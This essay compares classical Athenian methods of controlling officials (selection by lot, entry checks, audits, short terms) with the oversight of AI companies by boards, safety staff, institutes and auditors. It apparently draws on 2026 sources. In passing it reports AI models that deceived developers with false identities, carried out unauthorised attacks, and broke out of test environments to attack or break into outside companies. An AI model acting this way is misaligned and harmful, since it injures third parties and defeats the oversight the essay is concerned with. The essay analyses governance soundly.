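# Athenian accountability institutions as models for overseeing the people who oversee AI

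## Overseers of AI, and how Athens controlled its officials

Classical Athens was a Greek city-state governed as a democracy from about 508 to 322 BC. Its citizens spread public power widely and distrusted whoever held it. They questioned officials before their terms began, could remove them mid-term, and audited them at the end.

An AI overseer is a person or body with power to test, approve, restrict or stop an AI developer or its systems. A developer may win its overseer over with money, access or the prospect of a job. The overseer may also do the work badly, or use the position to favour one company or faction over another. Athens used procedures against all of these dangers for most of two centuries, and enough evidence survives to judge how they worked.

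### Four kinds of AI overseer

In late 2026, the overseers of AI are the directors and trustees of AI companies, the safety staff inside those companies, government testing institutes, and private auditors.

Directors have the strongest powers on paper. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a four-person Safety and Security Committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can halt a release it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. The memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission on questions of safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's terms, listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*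 (2025), gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not also sit on the company's board. The others may sit on both boards, so most of the people who supervise the company can also direct it. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he had seen no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Nobody has visibly used the committee's veto, so it is hard to tell from outside whether it deters unsafe releases or has no effect. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, relies on a trust that had the right to fill four of the seven seats on the company's board in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

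Safety staff know the systems far better than directors do but have less formal authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. Staff findings can still influence the outcome. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but argued that no private company should be the one to make it.

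A company can also rearrange its safety staff as it likes. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among existing teams. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained and that its research leaders all reported to Jain. Neither side disputes that different senior people are now responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone below Jain still keeps track of all the risks together.

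The rules these employees apply are largely the company's own. Fortune (2026) noted that European Union law requires the leading developers to adopt a safety policy, but that OpenAI's framework is otherwise voluntary. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, the legal department manages updates to that document. The board's committee sees material changes "for oversight", and the company publishes them in a changelog within thirty days. In July 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune that one of OpenAI's internal models appeared to have met the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards before development continues.

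Government institutes can examine a developer's models and report what they find. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra in late September 2026, after the model's release. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and had invented false identities to deceive software developers. The institute had no power to take the model off the market. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release by agreement with the companies.

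Two proposals from June 2026 would give an American evaluator more power. OpenAI's blueprint makes testing before release compulsory, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Khan also worries about capture, because CAISI would work out its methods with the firms it measures, and a body that keeps revising its own standards stays open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. If anything, that veto would make capture a greater worry, because it would give the firms a stronger reason to court the people who hold it.

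Of the overseers of AI, private auditors depend most on the companies they examine. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many contributors include three METR staff, reports that a developer usually grants access through a bespoke contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet do. Some legislators want governments to license private auditors, which would give the auditors a firmer footing but also create another office that needs supervision.

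Jackson's conclusion that governments should decide which models are safe enough has the same problem. If that decision moves from companies to governments, someone still has to choose the officials who make it, watch them and occasionally remove them.

### The city, its courts and its officials

At its height in the mid fifth century BC, in the time of the statesman Pericles, Athens and its countryside held up to a quarter of a million people. *Democracy* (Lane, 2024) estimates that about 60,000 of them were men with full citizen rights. Women, enslaved people and resident foreigners could not vote or hold office. "The people" in an Athenian decree therefore means roughly a quarter of the population, and the labour of enslaved people freed some of the time that citizens spent on politics.

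Athens became a democracy in steps. Solon, a lawgiver of the early sixth century, allowed anyone to seek redress for someone who had been wronged, and let people appeal to the popular court. Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution* (2008, translated by Frederic Kenyon), the main ancient account of the system, reports the view that the masses owed their strength above all to this right of appeal, since whoever controls the courts' votes controls the constitution. Cleisthenes came to power through a popular revolution in 508/7 and divided the citizens into ten new tribes, each mixing men from the town and the outlying districts. Pericles later introduced pay for jurors so that poor men could afford to serve.

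Three bodies did most of the governing. The Assembly, a meeting open to adult male citizens, voted on decrees. A herald invited anyone who wished to speak, but in practice a few prominent and mostly rich men did the talking and the rest chose between them. The Council of Five Hundred, drawn by lot each year, prepared the Assembly's business and supervised officials. Its ten tribal groups took turns presiding. The popular courts had no professional judges. A yearly lottery put citizens on the jurors' roll, and further lotteries assigned several hundred of those who turned up on the day to each case.

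Athens also chose most of its officials by lot. Lane estimates that Athenians elected about one in twelve, namely the military commanders and, later, the chief financial officials. An anonymous critic of the democracy remarked that the common people did not want to be chosen by lot as generals, because they did better when the most capable men held command. Athens thus had specialists, usually wealthy ones, in its most demanding posts and had amateurs judge them. This part of the arrangement most resembles the situation of AI overseers, who also need rare knowledge to do their work and answer, if at all, to people without it.

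Athenian law carefully defined who counted as an official. Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, reconstructs the definition mainly from a speech by the politician Aeschines. An official (*arche*) was a citizen over thirty who was chosen by lot or by a show of hands, passed an examination before taking up the post, served for more than thirty days, and faced an audit afterwards. Officials normally could also preside over a court and impose small fines, and they managed public money or public works. Aeschines explained that the law was meant to defeat anyone who admitted to holding a post but denied that it was the sort of post the restrictions covered. A member of a modern safety advisory group could make that argument with some justice, because the group only makes recommendations.

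Historians have disagreed about how many such officials there were. The *Constitution* gives about 700 at home and, in the same sentence, 700 abroad. The repetition looks like a copyist's error, and editors marked the second figure as corrupt, which cast doubt on the first as well. The historian A. H. M. Jones estimated the real number at about 350 by counting the offices that the *Constitution* goes on to describe one by one.

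Hansen recounted the offices in that description and found between 322 and 329 posts, excluding the Council. Inscriptions and speeches attest another 90 to 129 that the description omits, including the board of ten in charge of the warships and dockyards, which brings the total to between 412 and 458. Hansen then allowed for gaps in the record of civil offices and for perhaps 100 to 200 more officials who must have looked after state sanctuaries, although no source mentions them. This gave him 600 to 700, close enough to the ancient figure to make it credible. The last step is an inference from how temples worked, and a sceptic may reject it, but Jones's 350 is too low even without it.

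About 1,200 men, including the 500 councillors, held office in a given year. Hansen assumed that Athens had some 21,000 adult male citizens in the late fourth century, far fewer than in Pericles' day. On that assumption, about 8 per cent of the men over thirty were serving at any time. For most of them, the work took a few days a month or less.

The democracy fell twice. In 411 BC, during the long war with Sparta, an oligarchy called the Four Hundred briefly seized power. After Athens lost the war in 404, Sparta backed a second oligarchy, the Thirty. The Athenians restored the democracy in 403, and it lasted until 322, when the city lost its independence to Macedon. Most of what historians know about how Athens controlled its officials concerns the eighty years after the restoration, when citizens had recently lived under unchecked rulers.

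### The controls, and the evidence for them

Athens checked its officials before, during and after their terms. It chose most of them by lot, and an entry check (*dokimasia*) examined the standing and conduct of all of them, including those elected. During an official's term the Council supervised his work, the Assembly could remove him, and a citizen could start an impeachment (*eisangelia*) for treason, corruption or an attack on the democracy. In the fifth century the citizens could also vote to banish one man for ten years without a charge or a trial (ostracism). On leaving office, an official faced an end-of-term audit (*euthynai*) of his accounts and conduct. A citizen could also prosecute a man who had proposed a decree in the Assembly, using the challenge for illegality (*graphe paranomon*), which could annul the decree as well. Athens had no public prosecutors, so much of this system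 depended on the volunteer prosecutor, any citizen who chose to bring a public case.

Historians reconstruct the system mostly from litigants' court speeches, inscriptions, and the *Constitution*, a handbook that Aristotle or his students wrote in the fourth century BC. Scholars recovered it from a papyrus only in the 1890s.

The speakers were trying to win their cases, but a rival's reply sometimes provides a check on their claims. Hansen, for example, trusts Aeschines' paraphrase of the law on officials because Demosthenes, who spoke for the defence in the same case, never accused him of misquoting it. Often neither the other side's speech nor the verdict survives.

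Inscriptions are more neutral, but they survive by chance, and many boards kept their records on materials that have perished. Until excavators found a broken stone in the Agora, the city's main square, most scholars denied that democratic Athens in the fourth century had a single manager of its finances. The post is now thought to have been among the most important in the state, but the *Constitution* does not mention it. The *Constitution* is strongest on the institutions of the 320s, when it was written, and much weaker on the distant past. Most historians regard its description of a constitution under Draco, before Solon, as a later invention.

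This evidence mostly shows what the rules were and how Athenians used them in particular cases. None of it is statistical, and it rarely shows how often the rules caught a guilty man or ruined an innocent one.

### Five questions for each device

An Athenian procedure might suit AI overseers badly even if it served Athens well, because it relied on conditions the Athenians took for granted. James Madison and Benjamin Constant rejected the whole ancient model on such grounds. Constant argued in 1819 that citizens of a commercial society lack the leisure for it. Lane answers that ancient and modern democracies share the aim of controlling those in office but differ in how they mix the means. If Lane is right, it makes sense to examine each device separately and ask what it needs in order to work. The five questions below do that. They are a working test and come from neither the Athenians nor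 the modern literature.

1. Can the judges understand the conduct? Several hundred ordinary men could decide whether a treasurer had stolen, because they knew what theft was and could follow a simple account. Conduct in AI oversight is often harder to read. Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system, or the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development. Where no measure exists, a panel of experts is also partly guessing when it decides whether an overseer approved a model too readily.

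2. Can anyone still undo the harm when judgment comes? In 427 BC the Assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, an ally that had tried to leave the alliance. It thought better of this the next day, and a faster ship carried the new order there in time. Without that ship, no later trial of the men who had urged the massacre would have helped the Mytileneans. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin recounts. An audit at the end of the year could punish whoever had approved such a test, and would do nothing for the company on the receiving end.

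3. Will the person stay within reach? An Athenian official had his land, his family and his cults in one small territory, and exile cost him nearly all of it. An AI overseer can resign, move to another country or take a job with the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory gaps between industry and audit jobs, in both directions. Such a gap limits one kind of exit and leaves the others open.

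4. Are there enough suitable people? Athens found 1,200 men a year because most of the work was part-time and needed no special training. Khan counts roughly five leading AI developers in the United States. People who understand those companies' systems well enough to judge them have very often worked for one of them or hope to, and a rule that excluded everybody with such a tie might leave the posts empty. Brundage and colleagues list the supply of competent auditors among the most urgent obstacles to their own scheme.

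5. Will anyone accuse? Most Athenian controls lay idle until a citizen stood up and named someone. That took a person who knew of the offence, a body with a duty to hear the case, and some reason to take the trouble. A private auditor whose client can influence what appears in print is badly placed to accuse the client, and worse placed to accuse the client's own safety staff. Nathan Calvin, who thought that OpenAI had crossed its own threshold, had read the published framework and was willing to speak, but he made the charge to a magazine, and a magazine cannot summon anyone to answer it.

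## Choosing overseers by lot and checking them on entry

A company that can choose its own overseer has little need to bribe or mislead one. Athens guarded against this by filling most posts through a lottery among volunteers and questioning each winner in public before he took office. AI companies usually choose and pay their own auditors.

### The draw for office

The Athenians generally drew lots only among citizens over thirty who had put their names forward. Most boards had ten members, one from each tribe. The Athenians also drew reserves to replace anyone who failed the entry check. Aristotle records that a man could hold each civil post only once, except that he could sit on the Council twice.

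People still found a way to cheat. At one time the demes, the 139 local districts of Athens and its countryside, filled some of the posts, while whole tribes filled others, including those of the nine archons, the city's senior magistrates. According to Aristotle, the demes sold their places, so the Athenians moved the draw for most of these posts to the tribes. He does not explain how the sales worked, but buyers may have paid rivals to stay out of the draw, which would have been easier in a deme than in a tribe. Estimates of the number of adult male citizens in the late fourth century run from about 21,000 to about 30,000, an average of 150 to 215 per deme and 2,100 to 3,000 per tribe. If three men in a deme wanted a post, one could pay off the other two, whereas a buyer in a tribe would have had to find and satisfy rivals from a dozen or more demes. The draw itself may have been honest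 throughout, since a buyer who had already settled who was in it had no need to rig it.

The demes kept the draw for the Council and the dockyard guards. Council seats went to the demes roughly in proportion to their size, and a tribal draw would have ended that local representation. Aeschines later accused Demosthenes of buying his way onto the Council. Aeschines was his enemy, so the charge is poor evidence of what Demosthenes did, but Aeschines evidently thought a jury would believe it.

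Ancient writers never plainly explain why the Athenians adopted the lot. In an extract posted on Equality by Lot, a blog about random selection, the law professors Adriaan Lanni and Adrian Vermeule argue that one reason was to protect the Assembly's power. Officials who were chosen by chance, served briefly and shared their posts with colleagues had little opportunity to become powerful enough to threaten it. They cite the historian James Headlam, who thought that the whole object of the lot was mediocrity, since weak officials left the real power with the Assembly. Lanni and Vermeule treat this as one motive among several and also mention bribery and quarrels between elite factions.

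A reader of Equality by Lot objected to Lanni and Vermeule's explanation of the lot as a precaution, pointing out that after 403 BC panels drawn by lot took over the making of laws, and that courts drawn by lot could overrule the Assembly. Lanni and Vermeule never claimed that precaution was the only motive, so the objection does not refute them, but it does suggest that their explanation fits the treasurers and market inspectors better than the jurors, who had a great deal of power. In the courts, the Athenians used the lot mainly to prevent bribery.

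### The draw for the courts

Each year 6,000 citizens over thirty swore the jurors' oath and formed the pool from which the city drew its juries. By the 320s a juror carried a boxwood ticket that showed his name, his father's name, his deme and one of ten letters. Aristotle explains that the letters divided each tribe's jurors into ten roughly equal sections. Men who owed money to the state or had lost their civil rights could not serve. If a court convicted a debtor of serving unlawfully and fined him, he stayed in prison until he had paid both the fine and the debt.

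Being in the pool did not entitle a man to hear any particular case. On each court day, officials held the following draw, which the *Constitution* describes in detail.

1. Jurors who wanted to sit came to the entrance for their tribe and dropped their tickets into the chest that carried their letter.
2. An official shook the chests and pulled one ticket from each. The owner of that ticket hung the others from his chest in a column of slots on an allotment machine, and in return he was sure of a seat. The Athenians chose him by chance because a permanent ticket-hanger might have learned to rig the order.
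3. Another official fed black and white dice into a tube on the machine and let them out one by one. Each die decided the fate of one horizontal row of five tickets. After a white die, the five men served. After a black one, they took back their tickets and went home.
4. Each man who had won a seat drew a counter from a vase, and the letter on the counter fixed the court where he would sit. An official put his ticket in the chest for that court. The man also received a staff in the court's colour, so that the attendants would notice if he tried to enter a different one.
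5. Once the courts were full, a further draw matched the presiding magistrates to them.

Kenyon's translation has "twenty rooms" for drawing lots, where later scholars read twenty machines. In the 1930s the American historian Sterling Dow connected the Greek word with slotted stone slabs excavated in the Agora. Several survive, so historians can check the ancient description against them.

Juries were once easier to bribe. In the fifth century a group of jurors apparently sat with the same magistrate all year, so a litigant could learn well in advance who would judge him. The *Constitution* names the politician Anytus, on trial for losing the fortress of Pylos, as the first man to bribe a jury. Under the later system a briber could not know whom to pay until the jurors were on their way into court, which left him almost no time.

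A rich defendant could instead try to buy a share of the whole pool. Suppose he has bought 600 of the 6,000 jurors and his case goes to a court of 501. He can expect about 50 of his men on the jury, and in 95 draws out of 100 he will get between 37 and 63. He needs 251 for a majority, and the chance of that is less than one in 10 to the power of 100. If only 2,000 jurors turn up and all 600 of his are among them, he can expect 150, and the chance of a majority is still below one in a billion billion.

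Fifty bought votes might still decide a close case if the other 451 jurors split more evenly than about 55 to 45. The draw made bribery very expensive and its result uncertain, but a desperate defendant could have had a reason to try.

### The entry check

A man chosen by lot or election had to pass an entry check, the *dokimasia*, before taking office. The outgoing Council examined the next year's councillors. The nine archons went before the Council and then a popular court, and most other officials went before a court only.

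The *Constitution* records the questions that the archons had to answer. The examiner asked who the candidate's father and mother were, who their fathers were, and which demes the men belonged to. He asked whether the candidate had a shrine of Apollo and of household Zeus, where his family tombs were, and whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes, and had done his military service. The candidate then called witnesses, and the examiner asked whether anybody wished to accuse him. If someone did, both men spoke before the members voted. The members voted even if nobody came forward, so that they could still reject a candidate who had paid off his accusers.

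These questions established whether a man was a citizen and had behaved like one, not whether he could keep accounts or inspect a market. No Athenian source describes a test of skill. But the accusations could cover a candidate's whole life. Soon after the restoration of 403, a man called Philon was selected for the Council, and the speechwriter Lysias wrote a speech against him. The speaker alleged that Philon had sat out the civil war in safety across the border, and that his own mother had trusted him so little that she left the money for her burial with a man outside the family. Historians do not know whether Philon took his seat.

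Shortly before the city's surrender in 404, the Athenians elected the politician Theramenes as a general, but a court rejected him at the entry check as unfriendly to the democracy. The jurors had judged him correctly, but rejecting him did little to protect the democracy, which he helped overthrow within about a year as one of the Thirty. In 382 a court rejected Leodamas, whom the lot had made archon. His reserve, Evandros, was then accused of serving the Thirty, but we know he passed because his name appears in the list of archons. Two decades after the civil war, accusers were still using the check to pursue people from the losing side, although an amnesty protected most of them from prosecution. No record shows how many candidates failed the check or how many should have.

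Despite these abuses, the entry check suits AI overseers better than the lot does. A panel without technical training can understand facts about a person's shares, past employers, family connections and outside income. The people who know of a hidden tie are often former colleagues, and an open invitation to object gives them a reason to speak before the damage occurs. The check would miss an overseer who has no tie to a developer yet but hopes for a job with one.

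### The posts Athens would not leave to chance

Xenophon, a pupil of Socrates, reports that Socrates's accuser blamed him for ridiculing the choice of officials by lot. Socrates had supposedly argued that nobody would choose a ship's pilot, a builder or a flute-player that way. The Athenians partly accepted this point in practice. The Assembly elected all the military officers and a few civil officials: the treasurer of the military fund, the managers of the fund that paid for citizens to attend festivals, and the superintendent of springs, on whom much of the water supply depended.

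In these posts one incompetent man could lose an army or leave the city short of water. Elsewhere the Athenians split the work into small tasks and gave each to a board of ten, so an amateur had nine colleagues to correct him. They also let voters re-elect generals without limit, which would have made no sense if any citizen could do the job equally well.

Choosing the head of an AI testing institute by lot would therefore go further than Athens did, because the office resembles the superintendent of springs more than the inspectors of the market. But the Athenians also used the lot to assign people who already held a post to a particular piece of work, as when they matched magistrates to courts on the morning of a trial. This second use requires only that everyone in the draw be good enough, not that they all be equally able, and it stops litigants from shopping for a friendly judge. Modern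 auditing is vulnerable to the same kind of shopping.

### Who picks and pays the auditors of AI companies

Most current proposals would make audits of AI developers compulsory and license the auditors, but leave the choice of auditor with the developer.

The best known is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July. Its original text would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. That body would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and report at least every six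 months.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose which licensed verification organization they hire, though it includes several safeguards against conflicts of interest. For the yearly audit, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. To get a licence, verification organizations must demonstrate independence from the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. They must send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. An organization loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Congress would also receive a yearly report from its own auditors on whether the verifiers were independent.

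The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action. Trahan has since published a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on 4 December that Obernolte was not formally signed on to the new version, though he and Trahan were still talking. They also described two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release and, like Trahan's bill, relies on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

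The White House has moved faster than Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Unless the government sets selection rules before then, the developers will choose the first compulsory auditors themselves.

Connecticut has gone further than any other state. Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law includes a pilot programme in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five outside verifiers. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes their task as checking compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a state policy institute will evaluate the results. This scope is much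 wider than catastrophic risk, so success in catching breaches of privacy law would be weak evidence that the same bodies could judge a dangerous model.

California's SB 813 would have given developers protection from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Its supporters included Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification.

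*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, argues that under all these schemes developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. A verifier that wants more business would then have a reason to be lenient with its customers, so competition, which supporters expect to raise standards, could lower them. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that judged a developer too leniently would lose its own money when something went wrong.

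Insurance does give the judge a stake in being right, whereas the July text of the FRONTIER Act makes a licensed verifier immune from suits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A verifier that carelessly approved a model might lose its licence, but the victims could not collect from it. Yet an insurer can lose no more than its capital, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the size of any further loss stops affecting its decisions. Insurers also compete for clients, though a mistake costs them more than it costs an auditor.

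Freedman and Hadfield (2026) hope that such an insurance market will develop, but they argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that independent verification has to come first, because insurers have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic AI risks. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of licensed private regulators. They point out that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies during testing and that nobody noticed for months. Anthropic found the intrusions only when it searched its records after a similar incident at OpenAI. This is a good argument for outside verifiers, but Freedman and Hadfield do not discuss who should select them.

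Government could also do the testing itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine cases from high-risk industries, including nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft certification and company accounts. They classify auditors by who selects them. An auditor chosen by the company tends to be lenient so that it will be chosen again, whereas one appointed by a public body has a reason to do good work to be reappointed. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave audits of management and security to private firms under public supervision. The public body might need hundreds of staff. The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which division gives better results.

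### Random assignment in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did measure results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the more heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm that they hired and paid.

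Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

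Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the existing system and changed four things for the other 233.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they found.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back and repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning. The auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
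- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated ones earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

For comparison, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of the plants under the old system. There, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false figures sat just below it. Under the new rules, a false pass was 80 per cent less likely. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at those under the old system, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts.

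Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore cannot explain the improvement. Much of the misreporting that had looked like bad character was a response to who hired the auditors.

The experiment made all four changes together, so it cannot show the effect of random assignment alone. Duflo and colleagues think that each part needed the others. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee were too low, nobody would take the measurements. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately, but not from a randomised comparison.

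Repeat readings may be the most useful of the four for AI, but they are also the hardest to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument, and a second laboratory can rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. Repeating a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate is not a comparable check, because two careful and honest verifiers might disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second opinion could then teach auditors to guess the fashionable answer.

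The FRONTIER Act lets the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But a recheck under the bill depends on an official asking for one, and an official under pressure from the industry may not. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, knew they had a one in five chance of being rechecked. Randomly rechecking a fixed share of repeatable tests would be a modest amendment. So would paying verifiers centrally, since the bill already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

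### When the pool is small

In Gujarat, forty-two audit firms took part in the first year, and more volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. Connecticut's pilot will have at most five verifiers. Since there are only about five leading developers, each verifier would expect to work with each developer again soon, and a developer could afford to cultivate all five verifiers with consulting contracts or job offers. A draw prevents the developer from choosing its verifier, but it doesn't help if the developer has won over most of them.

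The odds are much worse here than in the Athenian courts. Suppose that 20 people are qualified to judge a developer's newest model and that 8 of them have a conflict of interest, such as shares in the company or a former job there. Of the 15,504 possible panels of five, 4,592 have at least three conflicted members, so a panel drawn at random has a conflicted majority about 30 per cent of the time. Only one panel in twenty has no conflicted member. Enlarging the panel to nine lowers the chance of a conflicted majority to about 20 per cent, still far too high. If the developer needs approval for three models in a year, and a separate panel of five decides on each, the chance that at least one panel has a conflicted majority is about 65 per cent, and one approval from such a panel may be all the developer needs.

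The larger share of conflicted people explains only part of the difference. If someone had bribed 40 per cent of the Athenian pool, as in the example, a court of 501 would still have had a bribed majority only about once in a million draws. Athens could seat 501 jurors because they needed no training.

An entry check before the draw would help. If it removes all 8 conflicted experts, no panel of five drawn from the remaining 12 will have a conflicted member. But three panels sitting at once would need 15 people. The check also finds only the ties that somebody knows about, and a strict one may leave too few people who understand the systems. Freedman and Hadfield are more optimistic about supply. They think testing groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the expertise but lack a system that requires and rewards independent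 work. If they are right, the pool should grow once the law creates demand. Until then, a developer with ties to two in five experts has a fair chance of getting a favorable panel from a random draw.

### Panels of ordinary citizens

Ordinary citizens are the one group of potential overseers that will not run short. Federica Carugati, a scholar of Athenian institutions, proposed in *Wired* in 2020 that a council of citizens, modelled on the Five Hundred, should regulate algorithms. In 2024 Belgium tried something more modest, asking sixty citizens drawn by lot to advise on European AI policy.

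Citizens could not run the tests, but much of what an AI overseer decides is not technical. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon, but has no special authority on how much medical progress or economic growth would justify a given chance of a massacre. Neither does a private verification organization that the developer pays, yet under the bill it makes this judgement in the first instance. A panel of several hundred citizens would be a more defensible choice for that part of the decision, and its size would protect it against bribery as it did the Athenian courts.

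The panel would also be open to influence because its members would know only what somebody chose to show them. Secrecy makes this worse, since companies and governments would be reluctant to give several hundred people the details of a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that could not influence the citizens directly would try to influence whoever prepared their briefing, much as buyers in the Athenian demes tried to influence the list of candidates rather than the lottery. The Athenian courts partly remedied this problem by having jurors hear an accuser as well as a defendant, and in public cases a water clock gave both sides the same time to speak. A citizens' panel on AI would need to hear from an opponent of the release who was as well prepared as the developer and had access to the same evidence.

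## Short terms, shared offices and permanent experts

A lottery and an entry check settle who gets a post, but they do little to keep the holder independent afterwards. After ten years of dealing with the same company, an examiner who started out independent may come to share its view of its own problems or hope for a job there. Athens gave most of its officials short terms and made them share their posts with colleagues. It relaxed these rules for the posts where it most needed skill.

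### One year and nine colleagues

Most officials served for one year and could not hold the same civil post again. A man could serve two years on the Council, but not consecutively, as Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren note in *Making direct democracy work* (2018). A few religious boards had longer terms, such as the four years served by the ten commissioners who ran the games at the Panathenaic festival.

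The president of the council had one of the shortest terms and some of the most sensitive duties. The fifty councillors on duty chose a new president by lot each day. For one night and one day he held the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries where the city kept its treasure and records, and he could never hold the post again. Aristotle gives the lengths of the ten periods of duty, which add up to 354 days, so about seven in ten councillors must have had a turn. A conspirator could not plan on getting the seal, and anyone who got it had only a day to misuse it.

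Aristotle thought that small bodies were easier to corrupt than large ones, by money or influence. The Athenians applied this idea to routine business such as collecting public rents. A board of ten leased out the mines and the right to collect taxes in front of the Council, and wrote on whitened tablets who owed what and when. A public slave kept the tablets. On the day a payment fell due, he took out only that day's list and handed it to another board of ten, the receivers, who struck off each sum as it came in, again in front of the Council. The next day the receivers read out how they had divided the money among the officials and asked whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing. A debtor who wanted his debt struck off without paying had to corrupt people who held different parts of the record, and they had to cheat in front of the Council.

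Some posts were demanding even though several officials shared them. Hansen thought that most posts were part-time, but Pritchard (2014), in *The Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens*, estimates that more than a third were full-time. The ten city commissioners, for example, had to stop people from building into the streets, make the dung collectors dump their loads well outside the walls, and remove the bodies of people who died in the road. Pritchard and Hansen also disagree about whether the city paid most officials after 403 BC. If it did not, a poor man in a full-time post gave up a year's earnings, and few poor men could have afforded a second year.

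### What officeholding taught the citizens

Athens had to fill 500 Council seats a year with men who could serve only twice, so it needed at least 250 newcomers annually, and more in practice because many served only once. Lyttkens and colleagues cite Hansen's estimate that every second citizen over thirty sat on the Council at least once. About a third of citizens were under thirty, so roughly a third of the whole citizen body had helped run the city. Lyttkens and colleagues infer that Athenians understood their political system better than modern citizens understand theirs.

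The participation figure is fairly secure because it rests on the number of seats and the size of the population. The claim about understanding is plausible but harder to check. A councillor spent a year inspecting warships, questioning the men who would replace him and watching receivers strike off debts. If he later sat on a jury that judged a receiver, he would know what a receiver was supposed to do, so rotation trained jurors as well as officials.

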